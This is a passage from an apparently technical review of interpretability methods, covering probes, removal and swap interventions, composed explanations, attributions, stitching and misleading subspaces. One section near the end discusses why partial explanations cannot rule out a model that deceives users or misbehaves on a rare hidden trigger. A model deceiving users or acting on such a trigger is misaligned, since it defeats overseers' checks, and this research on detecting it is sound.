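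The contrast is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the data and removed them on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12% of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The probe ranking also didn't account for how active each feature was, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. When the researchers took activity into account, removing the features that contributed most to the probe's reading changed 17.6% of answers. Some of the apparent gap between what the probe reads and what the network uses therefore came from how they had ranked the features.

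### Decodable, but hard to calculate with

The November 2026 preprint *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) is not further evidence of unused information, though it is easy to mistake for it. Serval studied four image encoders. For each action on an image, such as enlarging or shifting it, Serval fitted a linear map with an offset to predict the state after the action from the state before it. Enlarging and then shifting an image gives a different result from shifting and then enlarging it, so chaining the two maps in both orders should predict how the resulting states differ. A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting no difference scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

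In all four encoders, a linear probe at the last layer recovered the object's position, angle and size almost perfectly, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, but the chained maps for enlarging and shifting scored below zero, from −0.08 to −0.76.

The maps are Serval's own, and this experiment did not run later layers on the states they produced, so it can't show whether a suffix would use the object's position. At layer 6 of the encoder DINOv2, the score rose from −0.43 to 0.65 when Serval also fitted the maps to images that had already undergone one of the actions. The information was already there, but the first maps had not been fitted to the kind of states they were applied to. Near-perfect decoding does not guarantee that a simple calculation on the state will match the corresponding change in the world.

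### When a state counts as a representation

Some of the disagreement is about the word "represents". *Use and usability* (2026) begins with the least demanding sense, in which an internal state represents anything it carries information about. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and the state in the minimal example represents x₂.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on philosophy of cognitive science for a stricter account. It divides the system into an upstream and a downstream part, as F = S∘P does, and sets three criteria for saying that the states represent a property Y in some task:

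1. Information: the states carry information about Y.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: a state can, at least in principle, be wrong about Y.

An accurate probe is enough for the first criterion. If L is the probe's average cross-entropy loss, and H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the state, then

I(Y; z) ≥ H(Y) − L.

For a property with two equally common values, H(Y) is 1 bit, so a probe loss of 0.2 bits means the activations at the cut carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property.

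For the second, Harding proposes an edit to the state that reduces the information about Y and leaves everything else alone. If the suffix uses the information, its output should get worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the suffix decodes Y. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the suffix, and requires the edit to make every plausible one less certain. If g(z) is the set of probabilities that a probe g assigns to the values of Y, and a(z) is the edited state, the condition is

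H(g(a(z))) > H(g(z)) for every successful and plausible probe g.

Plausible probes might be linear and no larger than necessary, but Harding leaves the full list open.

The third criterion is meant to explain mistakes. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because the suffix processes the sentence as if "waltzes" were a verb. In that sense, the state misrepresents the word's part of speech. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to a network that almost matches an algorithm for detecting sameness. When the network treats two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong label, it is natural to say that the state misrepresents them.

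*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that Harding's account makes claims less general by tying representation to a task, and that misrepresentation need not be a criterion because it explains nothing by itself. The experiments support Harding on the first point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its J-lens vector for "Spanish" to name an author but not to continue a Spanish text, so a claim that the model uses this vector is incomplete unless it specifies the task. The second objection is more persuasive as a matter of definition, but mistakes are still useful as a test, because correcting a wrong value in the state should also correct the answer.

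### How removal can mislead

Removing a property from the state may not change the output even if the suffix uses that property. Suppose the state contains two copies of a positive input, z = (x₁, x₁), and the suffix returns the larger number. Setting one copy to zero has no effect, because the suffix returns the other, but setting both to zero changes the output. BERT showed signs of such a backup. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still predict them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Later layers may have recomputed the information from other words, or they may have used traces that the method missed, since it removes only what linear probes can find.

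Researchers can respond by removing the property from all later layers as well, or by removing suspected backups together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* automates the second approach with an adversarial search for the combination whose removal does the most damage.

Removing a property can also change the output when that property makes no difference on any real input. Suppose x₂ always lies between 1 and 2, and the suffix returns z₁ if z₂ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, so the output is x₁ for every real input. Setting z₂ to zero changes the output, but only because the prefix never produces that value. Replacing z₂ with its average, or with its value for another input, leaves the output at x₁.

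Researchers who remove features instead of replacing them can at least check for general damage. In the experiment with the truth probe, the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the state's length on average. These checks rule out a broken model, but the state could still be slightly unnatural in a way that happens to affect the answer.

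Removing one property may also remove others. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the correct labels back to BERT as extra numbers and retraining the last step. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy returned to 97%, so the loss of the labels was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

### Tests that would settle a given case

The small examples show how wrong a single test can be. The table lists what each test would find for one number in the state, z₂ in the first three cases and z₁ in the last.

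| Case | Probe | Add 1 | Set to zero | Swap in another input's value | Used on real inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored input | accurate | no effect | no effect | no effect | no |
| Constant number | nothing to find | large effect | no effect | no effect | no |
| Number always above a threshold | accurate | no effect | large effect | no effect | no |
| Two copies, larger one counts | accurate | effect | no effect | effect if the new value is larger | yes |

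Only the swap gives the right result in all four cases, and in the last it has an effect for only about half of all pairs. To show convincingly that the model uses a property, researchers would therefore start with a probe that beats a suitable control on new inputs. They would then swap the part of the state the probe reads between inputs that differ in the property, and check that the output changes as predicted while unrelated answers stay the same. Swapping the whole state provides a baseline, and swapping an unrelated part shows how much effect any disturbance would have. Replacing the property with its average, at the cut and in later layers, tests whether the model needs it. Finally, when the model answers wrongly and the probe reads the wrong value, correcting that value should correct the answer.

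Serval's weekday experiment includes several of these steps. The language model SmolLM3 completed sentences such as "If today is Monday, then two days later it will be", and Serval used fitted maps to edit the state at the last token and move the day forward. From layer 28 of 36, the answer moved by the right number of days in 64% to 73% of cases. This was close to the effect of inserting the real state for the other day, while maps fitted to shuffled examples worked in only 9% to 21% of cases. Before layer 22, even the real state had no effect, so a failed edit there would not have been evidence against the edit. In the late layers, the suffix clearly uses the day. But moving the state from the average for one day to the average for another worked nearly as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the model computes with anything like Serval's maps.

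Concluding that information is unused takes more care than concluding that it is used, because one successful swap can establish use for that input, while a failed swap may be due to a backup or a poorly chosen direction. If a probe is accurate but swapping along its direction has no effect, removing that direction from all later layers has no effect either, and swapping the whole state does have an effect, then it is reasonable to conclude that the suffix doesn't use the property in that form for that task.

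## Do two accurate partial explanations make an accurate whole?

Accurate accounts of the prefix and the suffix can still combine into a poor account of the network. The suffix may magnify a small error in the account of the prefix. The account of the suffix may also be accurate only for states that the prefix never produces.

### How errors travel through layers

Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, proved two theorems about how an explanation that suits one layer carries over to others. They treat an explanation as a function of the input and the network's answer, such as a highlighted image or a sentence. The state at a layer is consistent with an explanation if inputs with similar explanations always produce similar states, and it is explainable if inputs that produce similar states always have similar explanations.

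If the state at one layer is consistent with an explanation, so are the states at all later layers. Explainability extends in the opposite direction, from one layer to all earlier layers and the input.

Both proofs assume a limit on how much each layer can stretch the distance between two states. Suppose two inputs have similar explanations, so that their states at some layer are at most β apart. If the next n layers can stretch distances by factors of at most l₁ to lₙ, the states after them are at most

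β · l₁ · l₂ · … · lₙ

apart, so they are still similar. For explainability, the proof starts from two nearby states at an earlier layer. They are still fairly close when they reach the explainable layer, so their explanations must be similar too.

The toy network is a counterexample to the converse of each theorem. Let the explanation be the pair (a, b), which is also the state at the first hidden layer. The second hidden layer is consistent with the explanation, since a and b determine c and d. But the layer isn't explainable, because the inputs (2, 1) and (−1, 0) both give c = d = 0 while their explanations are (1, 3) and (0, 0). The input is explainable but not consistent, because (−1, 0) and (−5, −1) are far apart but share the explanation (0, 0).

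The guarantee can also be too weak to use. Over twenty layers, a difference of 0.01 can grow to about 10,486 if each layer can at most double it (0.01 × 2²⁰), but only to about 0.067 if each layer stretches it by a factor of at most 1.1 (0.01 × 1.1²⁰). A real difference would reach these worst cases only if every layer stretched it as much as possible.

The same reasoning gives a bound for two joined accounts. Call the analyst's accounts P̂ and Ŝ. Then

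|F(x) − Ŝ(P̂(x))| ≤ |S(P(x)) − S(P̂(x))| + |S(P̂(x)) − Ŝ(P̂(x))|.

The first term on the right is the error in P̂ after the suffix has amplified it. The second is the error in Ŝ at P̂(x), a state that comes from the analyst's account and that the network may never produce. Testing Ŝ only on states the network does produce therefore does not measure the second term.

### Counting mistakes instead of measuring distances

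Errors are easier to add up when the explanation uses discrete values, such as words or true-or-false statements, because each value is either right or wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) studies explanations of this kind. Suppose the account of the prefix gives the right value at the cut for all but 1% of inputs, and the account of the suffix, given the network's actual value there, predicts the right output for all but 1%. The joined account is then wrong on at most 2% of inputs, because both steps are right on all the others.

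This answer is reassuring for a single cut, provided both accounts use the same values and the researchers tested them on the same kinds of input. It is less reassuring with more cuts. With twenty parts and 1% error in each, the bound is 20%, or about 18% if the mistakes are independent. With a hundred such parts, the general bound reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees any accuracy.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer they trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each formula lists ten conditions, such as "x₀ or not x₂", and the model must determine whether any choice of true and false for the five variables satisfies all ten conditions. According to their explanation, the first layer turns the text into a list of conditions. Thirty-four neurons in the second layer then test particular choices, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active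 enough.

| Part | Account of this part alone is wrong | Outputs that change when the account replaces everything up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| List of conditions | less than 0.01% | 4.2% |
| Pattern of active neurons | 18% | 1.3% |
| Final answer | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Adding the errors of the two parts gives an upper bound of about 19% on how often the whole explanation disagrees with the model. The measured disagreement was only about 1.3% of formulas. Most mistakes about the neurons did not change the answer, because a single active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable".

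The account of the first layer listed the right conditions in every test, but running it in place of that layer changed 4.2% of the outputs. The real state contains more than this list, and the later computation evidently uses some of the extra information.

A simpler account of the neurons got their pattern wrong for 31% of formulas instead of 18%. Yet the whole explanation then disagreed with the model on only 0.3% of formulas, so the less accurate account of a part gave the more accurate whole. (When the explanation took over the neurons' role, both accounts relied on setting active neurons to 2, although 0.5 already counted as active. Without this adjustment, about 25% of outputs changed with the more detailed account and 13.5% with the simpler one.)

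The researchers then replaced 1% of the conditions in their explanation with random ones. Since each formula has ten conditions, this corrupted nearly 10% of the formulas. Separate tests of the two later parts gave the same scores as before, because those tests start from the model's real states. The errors showed only in the joined explanation, where disagreement rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

### States that no input produces

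Accounts are harder to join when researchers tested them on different states. Suppose we cut the toy network after its second hidden layer, where the state is (c, d) and the suffix computes y₁ = c − d. Since c and d are never both positive, no input produces the state (1, 1). An analyst might describe the suffix by the rule "y₁ equals c if c is positive, and −d otherwise". This rule is exact for every input to the network, but at (1, 1) it gives 1, while the suffix returns 0.

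The rule explains the network's ordinary behaviour well enough that rejecting it because of (1, 1) would be a mistake, but it is not good enough to predict what happens when someone edits the state. Even an interchange intervention can produce the impossible state (1, 1). For example, the input (11, 9) gives the state (0, 1), and (1, −1) gives (1, 0), so running the first input with the value of c from the second gives (1, 1).

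*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is hard to intervene on a network without producing internal states that it would not reach naturally. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper's general proof covers almost every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. The altered states also differed measurably from natural ones in tests of three methods: steering with average differences, sparse autoencoders, and a form of distributed alignment search.

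Such a difference is harmless if the suffix ignores it. But it can also make an experiment succeed for the wrong reason, as Grant and colleagues show with a small example. A state has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and the suffix has three units:

u = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

v = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

w = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if any unit is on, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. A researcher steers from B to A by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

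| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | (u, v, w) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| First B state, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| Second B state, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

Steering works both times, but for the first B state it works by turning on w, which is off for every natural state. An account of the suffix based on this experiment would describe a pathway that no natural state activates.

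The altered state may also cause trouble later. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a number that represents the context and a third class, C. When the context number is below 0.75, the steered state still leads to A. Just above 0.75 it leads to C, although no natural state leads to C at a value that low. Nobody can test every context, and a researcher who tested only low values would see no problem with the intervention.

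One remedy is to penalise interventions that move the state too far from natural states. Grant and colleagues added such a penalty to distributed alignment search on a language model with 7 billion parameters, which reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. In a small artificial network, directions found with a similar penalty also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller shift makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses how to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. A real network has no ground truth for this, because nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

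### Joining attributions

Many explanations give each input a share of the output, called an attribution, instead of describing the computation. Whether attributions for two parts of a network combine correctly depends on how the analyst defines attribution.

Gradients combine exactly, because of the chain rule:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂S/∂zⱼ) · (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ).

When the network is cut after the first hidden layer, the derivatives of y₁ at the toy input (11, 9) are 0.5 with respect to a and −0.1 with respect to b. Increasing x₁ raises both a and b at a rate of 1, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Increasing x₂ lowers a and raises b at the same rate, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 4.4 for x₁ and −5.4 for x₂, which add up to −1, the value of y₁.

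The total is correct because the toy network has no biases, the constants that most networks add at each layer. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) shows that in a ReLU network with biases, the attributions at a layer add up to the score only when the biases of all later layers are included. For a photograph of a gazelle, the image classifier ResNet-50 gave the correct class a score of 18.3, but at many layers the attributions summed to a negative number. After Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases and retrained the network, the score was 20.2, and the attributions at every layer summed to that score. An account of how z contributes to the output can therefore omit a large amount that the suffix adds by itself. The heat maps of important regions did not improve much, though, so a complete total may matter little when the explanation is a heat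 map.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, also give the right totals, but they do not combine exactly. They compare the real input with a baseline, such as (0, 0). The analyst switches the inputs from their baseline values to their real ones, one at a time and in every possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is switched, taken over all these orders.

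Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a long time when there are many inputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) therefore calculates or approximates the values for each model in a series and passes them backwards. If the explanation of the suffix attributes part of the output to a, the method divides that part between x₁ and x₂ in proportion to their shares of a. Chen and colleagues prove that the total stays correct at every stage. The individual values are exact if every model is linear and approximate otherwise.

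The toy network shows the difference for the input (11, 9) and the baseline (0, 0). x₁ contributes 6.5 to a and 11 to b, and x₂ contributes −4.5 to a and 9 to b. In the suffix, a contributes 1 to y₁ and b contributes −2. The value passed back to x₁ is therefore 1 × 6.5/2 − 2 × 11/20 = 2.15.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4.4 | −5.4 | −1 |
| Shapley values passed back through the cut | 2.15 | −3.15 | −1 |
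| Shapley values of the whole network | 1.6 | −2.6 | −1 |

The Shapley values for each part are exact here, but joining them does not give the Shapley values of the whole network, and the totals do not reveal the mismatch. The calculation for the whole network includes the input (11, 0), which gives the state (11, 11) and a score of 3.3. The separate calculation for the suffix omits that state because it only combines the values 2 and 20 with zeros.

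An approximation may still be the best option. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model uses a credit score and a fraud score from other companies. None of the companies wants to share its model, but each can explain its own and pass on the resulting values. In a simulation with 22 features, this method identified influential features about as well as the best methods that need access to all the models, and it was much faster. But it can give different values for two series of models that compute the same function, so the explanation may depend on where one model ends and the next begins. Chen and colleagues suggest that exact methods or simpler models may be better for high-stakes decisions.

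### Heat maps that ignore the later layers

Some methods pass a quantity called relevance backwards through an image classifier, using rules that differ from the gradient. They start from the score of one class and end with a heat map of the image, which supposedly shows why the network chose that class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the maps from most of these methods hardly depend on the later layers.

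One common rule counts only positive contributions. Suppose a network has two units per layer, and the rule sends 60% of each unit's relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left unit, the next layer down has (0.6, 0.4), and after five layers the values are about (0.5002, 0.4998). Starting on the right gives (0.4998, 0.5002), so the result barely depends on which output the analyst wanted to explain.

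At each layer, the rule multiplies by another matrix that has no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. This doesn't happen with ordinary gradients because their matrices also have negative entries.

The researchers tested the methods on 200 ImageNet photographs. For most methods, relevance that started in two random directions near the output ended in almost the same direction near the input, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Heat maps for the correct class and for a random class were nearly identical. For one photograph, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same. DeepLIFT, the method Chen and colleagues use for the neural networks in a series, did not have this problem.

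These maps mainly show what the prefix responds to in the image, although they appear to explain the decision. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this because most test images contain only one object and it is easy to blame the network for a strange map. A simple check is to replace the weights of the last layers with random numbers. This changes the network's answers, so a faithful map should change too.

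### What is lost when an explanation replaces part of the network

The most direct test of a joined account is to run it in place of the network, as in the 2-SAT experiment. Explanations of language models reproduce the network less accurately than the 2-SAT explanation did. Without error nodes to correct it, Anthropic's 2025 transcoder changed the model's top next-token prediction on half of the test prompts. In the 2026 weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, running only the needed pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94.

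Whether such an increase is small depends on the scale. Researchers often report the share of performance recovered,

(L_deleted − L_explained) / (L_deleted − L_original),

where L is the loss with the part deleted, with the explanation in its place, or with the original part. Deleting an important part ruins the model, so almost any replacement scores well. If the loss without any useful computation were 10, the result from Bushnaq and colleagues would count as 97% recovered, even though the original model had reached the same loss early in its training. OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2024, when it inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries into GPT-4. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

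### Must an explanation cover 99%?

In a dialogue, ryan_greenblatt and colleagues debate how high this share needs to be. Nanda thought that explaining an important part of a model could be useful even if much remained unexplained. The best example at the time was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the scores of words the model would otherwise repeat from the text. That description accounted for 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version accounted for 30% to 40%.

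Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who took the sceptical side, pointed out that GPT-2 Small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a ruined model. By a rough estimate in the dialogue, an explanation that covers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance accounts for a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that covers 90% might therefore include only abilities that weaker models share and omit whatever makes the stronger model dangerous. So they arrived at a threshold of about 99% for large models.

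Nanda found the argument compelling but questioned what the missing 1% consists of. Most of the important difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 might come from a few places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. If so, researchers could study those places directly. One test suggested in the dialogue is to use an explanation of a large model to improve a small one, then see whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large one's performance on tasks where the large one is much better. This test would give credit for explaining the right 1% but not for explaining basic grammar.

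Nanda also doubted that all of the lost performance shows a fault in the explanation. Replacing a part's output can change the scale that later layers depend on, or remove something that another part normally cancels. The sceptics replied that the explanation might be wrong in an important way. Both can happen, and the drop in performance alone doesn't show which did. Retraining the rest of the model around the explanation could remove these side effects, but the retrained layers might also learn to supply what the explanation lacks.

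The sceptics seem right that a high average share recovered is weak evidence that an explanation covers a model's most advanced abilities. This is also a reason not to treat 99% as a general threshold, because two explanations can reach the same average when only one of them captures the behaviour that matters. An explanation of how a model refuses harmful requests should be tested on such requests, however much it recovers on ordinary text.

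### Why it is harder to rule a behaviour out

A partial account can show that a mechanism exists, since a well-controlled swap at the cut is enough evidence. The finding holds even if other mechanisms exist alongside it and most of the state remains unexplained.

To show that a model never deceives its users, researchers would have to cover every input and everything in the state that could affect the output. Nanda was pessimistic about trying to rule out a deceptive feature by listing all of a model's features, and thought this would require explaining something like 99.9%. Even that may not be enough. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, an explanation that always predicts good behaviour is right on 99.99% of prompts. Researchers would need to test about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour once. If it depends on a trigger that never appears in those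 kinds of prompts, testing more of them won't reveal it.

Errors in the two accounts can also coincide. A rare trigger may change only a small part of the state, which the account of the prefix treats as noise. The account of the suffix may never have been tested on states with that change. Both accounts could then score almost perfectly on average and be wrong about the same few inputs.

A complete account of one part can still rule something out. In the toy network, for every state at the first hidden layer, class 2 wins only if a is less than 0.2b. So if a is at least 0.2b for a given input, we can exclude class 2 without knowing how the prefix computed a and b. Excluding it for a whole set of inputs takes a two-step proof through the hidden layer. For language models, researchers don't yet have even such a rule for the suffix.

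## How much of the explanation comes from the analyst's own translation?

The numbers in a state have no labels, so every account of the prefix or the suffix includes a translation supplied by the analyst. This translation may be a probe's weighted sum, the rotation in distributed alignment search, or a verbalizer as large as the model it describes. If the translation is powerful enough, it can do part of the computation, and the analyst may then mistakenly attribute that part to the network.

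Suppose a state consists of two values, p and q, each 0 or 1, and an analyst wants to know if the network has computed whether they differ. No weighted sum with a threshold gives the right answer in all four cases. A probe with one hidden layer does, by computing ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p). Its perfect accuracy shows that the state contains both p and q, but the probe compared them, and the network may never do so.

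*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interchange interventions are safer only when the translation is restricted, even though they require the suffix to respond correctly to a swap.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

Sutter's team allows any invertible map φ in place of the rotation in distributed alignment search. With base state z_b, donor state z_d and Π keeping only the swapped coordinates, the suffix receives

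z′ = φ⁻¹(φ(z_b) + Π(φ(z_d) − φ(z_b))).

They prove that, under five assumptions, a suitable φ exists at every layer for any algorithm that solves the task. With that φ, every swap gives the output the algorithm predicts.

| Assumption | Does it hold in practice? |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite | yes for text and digital images, no for arbitrary real numbers |
| No layer turns two different inputs into the same state | almost certainly for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored; ReLU layers can break it |
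| At every layer, some state leads to each possible output without a tie | not always, since a language model may have tokens that can never win, but such tokens seem to be rare |
| The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare unit in each layer | usually, if the network is large and the algorithm small |
| The network solves the task | depends on the network |

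The network that adds three whole numbers illustrates the proof. We first choose φ so that each coordinate of a translated state identifies the whole input by itself, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. If we number the inputs so that [1, 3, 5] is 17 and [4, 5, 6] is 42, their translated states are (17, 17) and (42, 42).

Now let the first coordinate stand for S₁, the sum of the first two numbers. Swapping it from input 42 into input 17 gives (42, 17), a pair that no input produces. The inverse map has to turn this pair into some state, and the analyst can choose which. The algorithm predicts 9 + 5 = 14, so the analyst picks an unused state from which the suffix outputs 14. Such a state always exists, because tiny changes to a state don't alter the winning output, so each output has more states than the inputs could occupy. The proof repeats this for every possible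 swap, layer by layer.

Another analyst may believe that the network adds the last two numbers first. The predicted output after the swap is then 1 + 11 = 12, and a different φ pairs (42, 17) with a state that leads to 12. Both algorithms match the same network perfectly. In effect, φ⁻¹ contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the suffix only has to be able to produce each one. The prefix never produces the states in this table, so the proof depends on how the suffix behaves outside its normal range.

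A real computer could not store this φ, because a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, too few to identify every prompt. The theorem also does not show whether training can find a suitable map, so the team tested that separately.

### How well trained maps do

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest selects individual neurons, the next is a linear map like the one in distributed alignment search, and the most powerful is a reversible neural network with up to ten layers.

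One test repeated the experiment in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, accuracy for the two equality variables again fell sharply in the third hidden layer, but with the reversible network it was close to perfect in every layer. The drop therefore doesn't show that the third layer has lost the two separate answers. However, the small network may not still use them, since the most powerful maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

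The rival algorithm, which stores only the first object, stayed at about 50% even with the reversible network, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists here too if its assumptions hold. The reversible network fitted over 99% of 1,000 training examples, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on the examples it had trained on. The team found no two inputs with the same state, so the network was probably too small to store the table.

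In the language-model test, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and continues "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Of the four Pythia models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With reversible maps, the algorithm matched all four models with 100% accuracy when their weights were random. After training, this accuracy fell for the two smallest models.

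The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, and even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. Training seems to make the variable easier to extract. When the team repeated the test on five other training runs of this model, the reversible map failed on one that had learned the task, possibly because the map's training went badly.

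### What linear maps buy and what they cost

The best argument for linear maps comes from networks whose algorithm is known. The condition "(A and B) or (B and C)" is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". Sutter's team trained one network to store "A and B" and "B and C" in its second layer, and another to store "B" and "A or C". They then tested both algorithms on both networks.

| Network trained to store | Map | Match with "(A and B) or (B and C)" | Match with "B and (A or C)" |
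|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | linear | perfect | about 75% |
| "A and B", "B and C" | reversible | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| B, "A or C" | linear | about 65% | perfect |
| B, "A or C" | reversible | perfect | perfect |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while reversible maps barely distinguished the two algorithms. But the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map.

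A linear map can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. In a network trained only to solve this task, the linear match with the first algorithm rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while the reversible match stayed near-perfect. The network may have kept the algorithm and changed how it encoded the variables, though the team presents this only as a hypothesis. Part of a match can also come from the linear map itself, since linear maps sometimes matched the name task more often than the model solved it.

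Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They lean towards linear maps in the name task but say they can't formally justify that preference. Asiaee (2026) uses a stricter method in *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification*, keeping some units and replacing the rest with constants or weighted sums of the kept ones. This leaves the translation little room to compute anything, but it will miss a variable spread over many units.

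### Joining the prefix of one network to the suffix of another

In model stitching, the translation runs between two networks. As *KLAS* (2026) describes it, researchers freeze both networks and train only a connecting layer T, so that

S′(T(P(x)))

works about as well as the network that S′ came from. Here P is the prefix of one network and S′ the suffix of the other.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 to compare what image classifiers had learned. In 2021, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak used it to show that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be joined with little loss of accuracy. These results suggested that successful networks learn similar representations.

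However, a stitch can succeed when the two states have little in common. Suppose the prefix of another network outputs a single number s, which is 1 when our toy network would choose class 1 and −1 when it would choose class 2. We connect it to the toy suffix with the layer

T(s) = (2, 10 − 10s).

The suffix receives (2, 0) or (2, 20) and gives the right class every time. But s contains only the answer, so nobody could recover a and b from it. Even a simple connecting layer can turn a finished answer into a state that produces that answer.

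Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of this in small image classifiers. Stitches reached high accuracy even when they joined a late layer of the first network to a much earlier layer of the second. The team suspected that the connecting layers were producing other states that led to similar results, rather than reproducing the states the suffix normally receives. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) confirms that a connecting layer trained for task performance can produce states far outside the suffix's normal range. Similarity measured this way sometimes fails to identify the corresponding layers of two networks with the same design. The paper also examines training T to reproduce the second network's own states instead.

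Even a close match between states would not show how each prefix computed them. One classifier might recognise ships by their hulls and another by the water around them, and stitching them together could still work well because both states indicate "ship". *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes this objection and argues that similar networks should also rely on similar patterns in the input.

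When a stitch fails, the connecting layer may be the cause. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), a study of networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions, therefore also stitches each network to itself. Any loss in that control comes from the stitching, since both halves come from the same network. The control helps to interpret failed stitches but not successful ones. To interpret a success, researchers could stitch the suffix to an untrained prefix, or to one trained on a different task, and measure how much accuracy remains.

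### A swap that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that even a single linear direction can mislead. Their example is a network that turns a number x into the state (x, 0, x) and then computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The suffix ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero. Only h₃ transmits the input to the output.

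If we now swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the donor, the base state (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The two inputs differ along v only because h₁ differs, and h₁ has no effect on the output. The output changes because the swap also changes h₂, which normally never varies. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone would not have changed the output.

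The team looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences like those about Juana and Kristi. At layer 8, they used distributed alignment search to find directions for the order of the names, both in the residual stream and inside the MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little. The MLP's output weights reduce its 3,072 internal numbers to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's log-odds in favour of the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

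| What they swapped | Reduction in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's internal numbers | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
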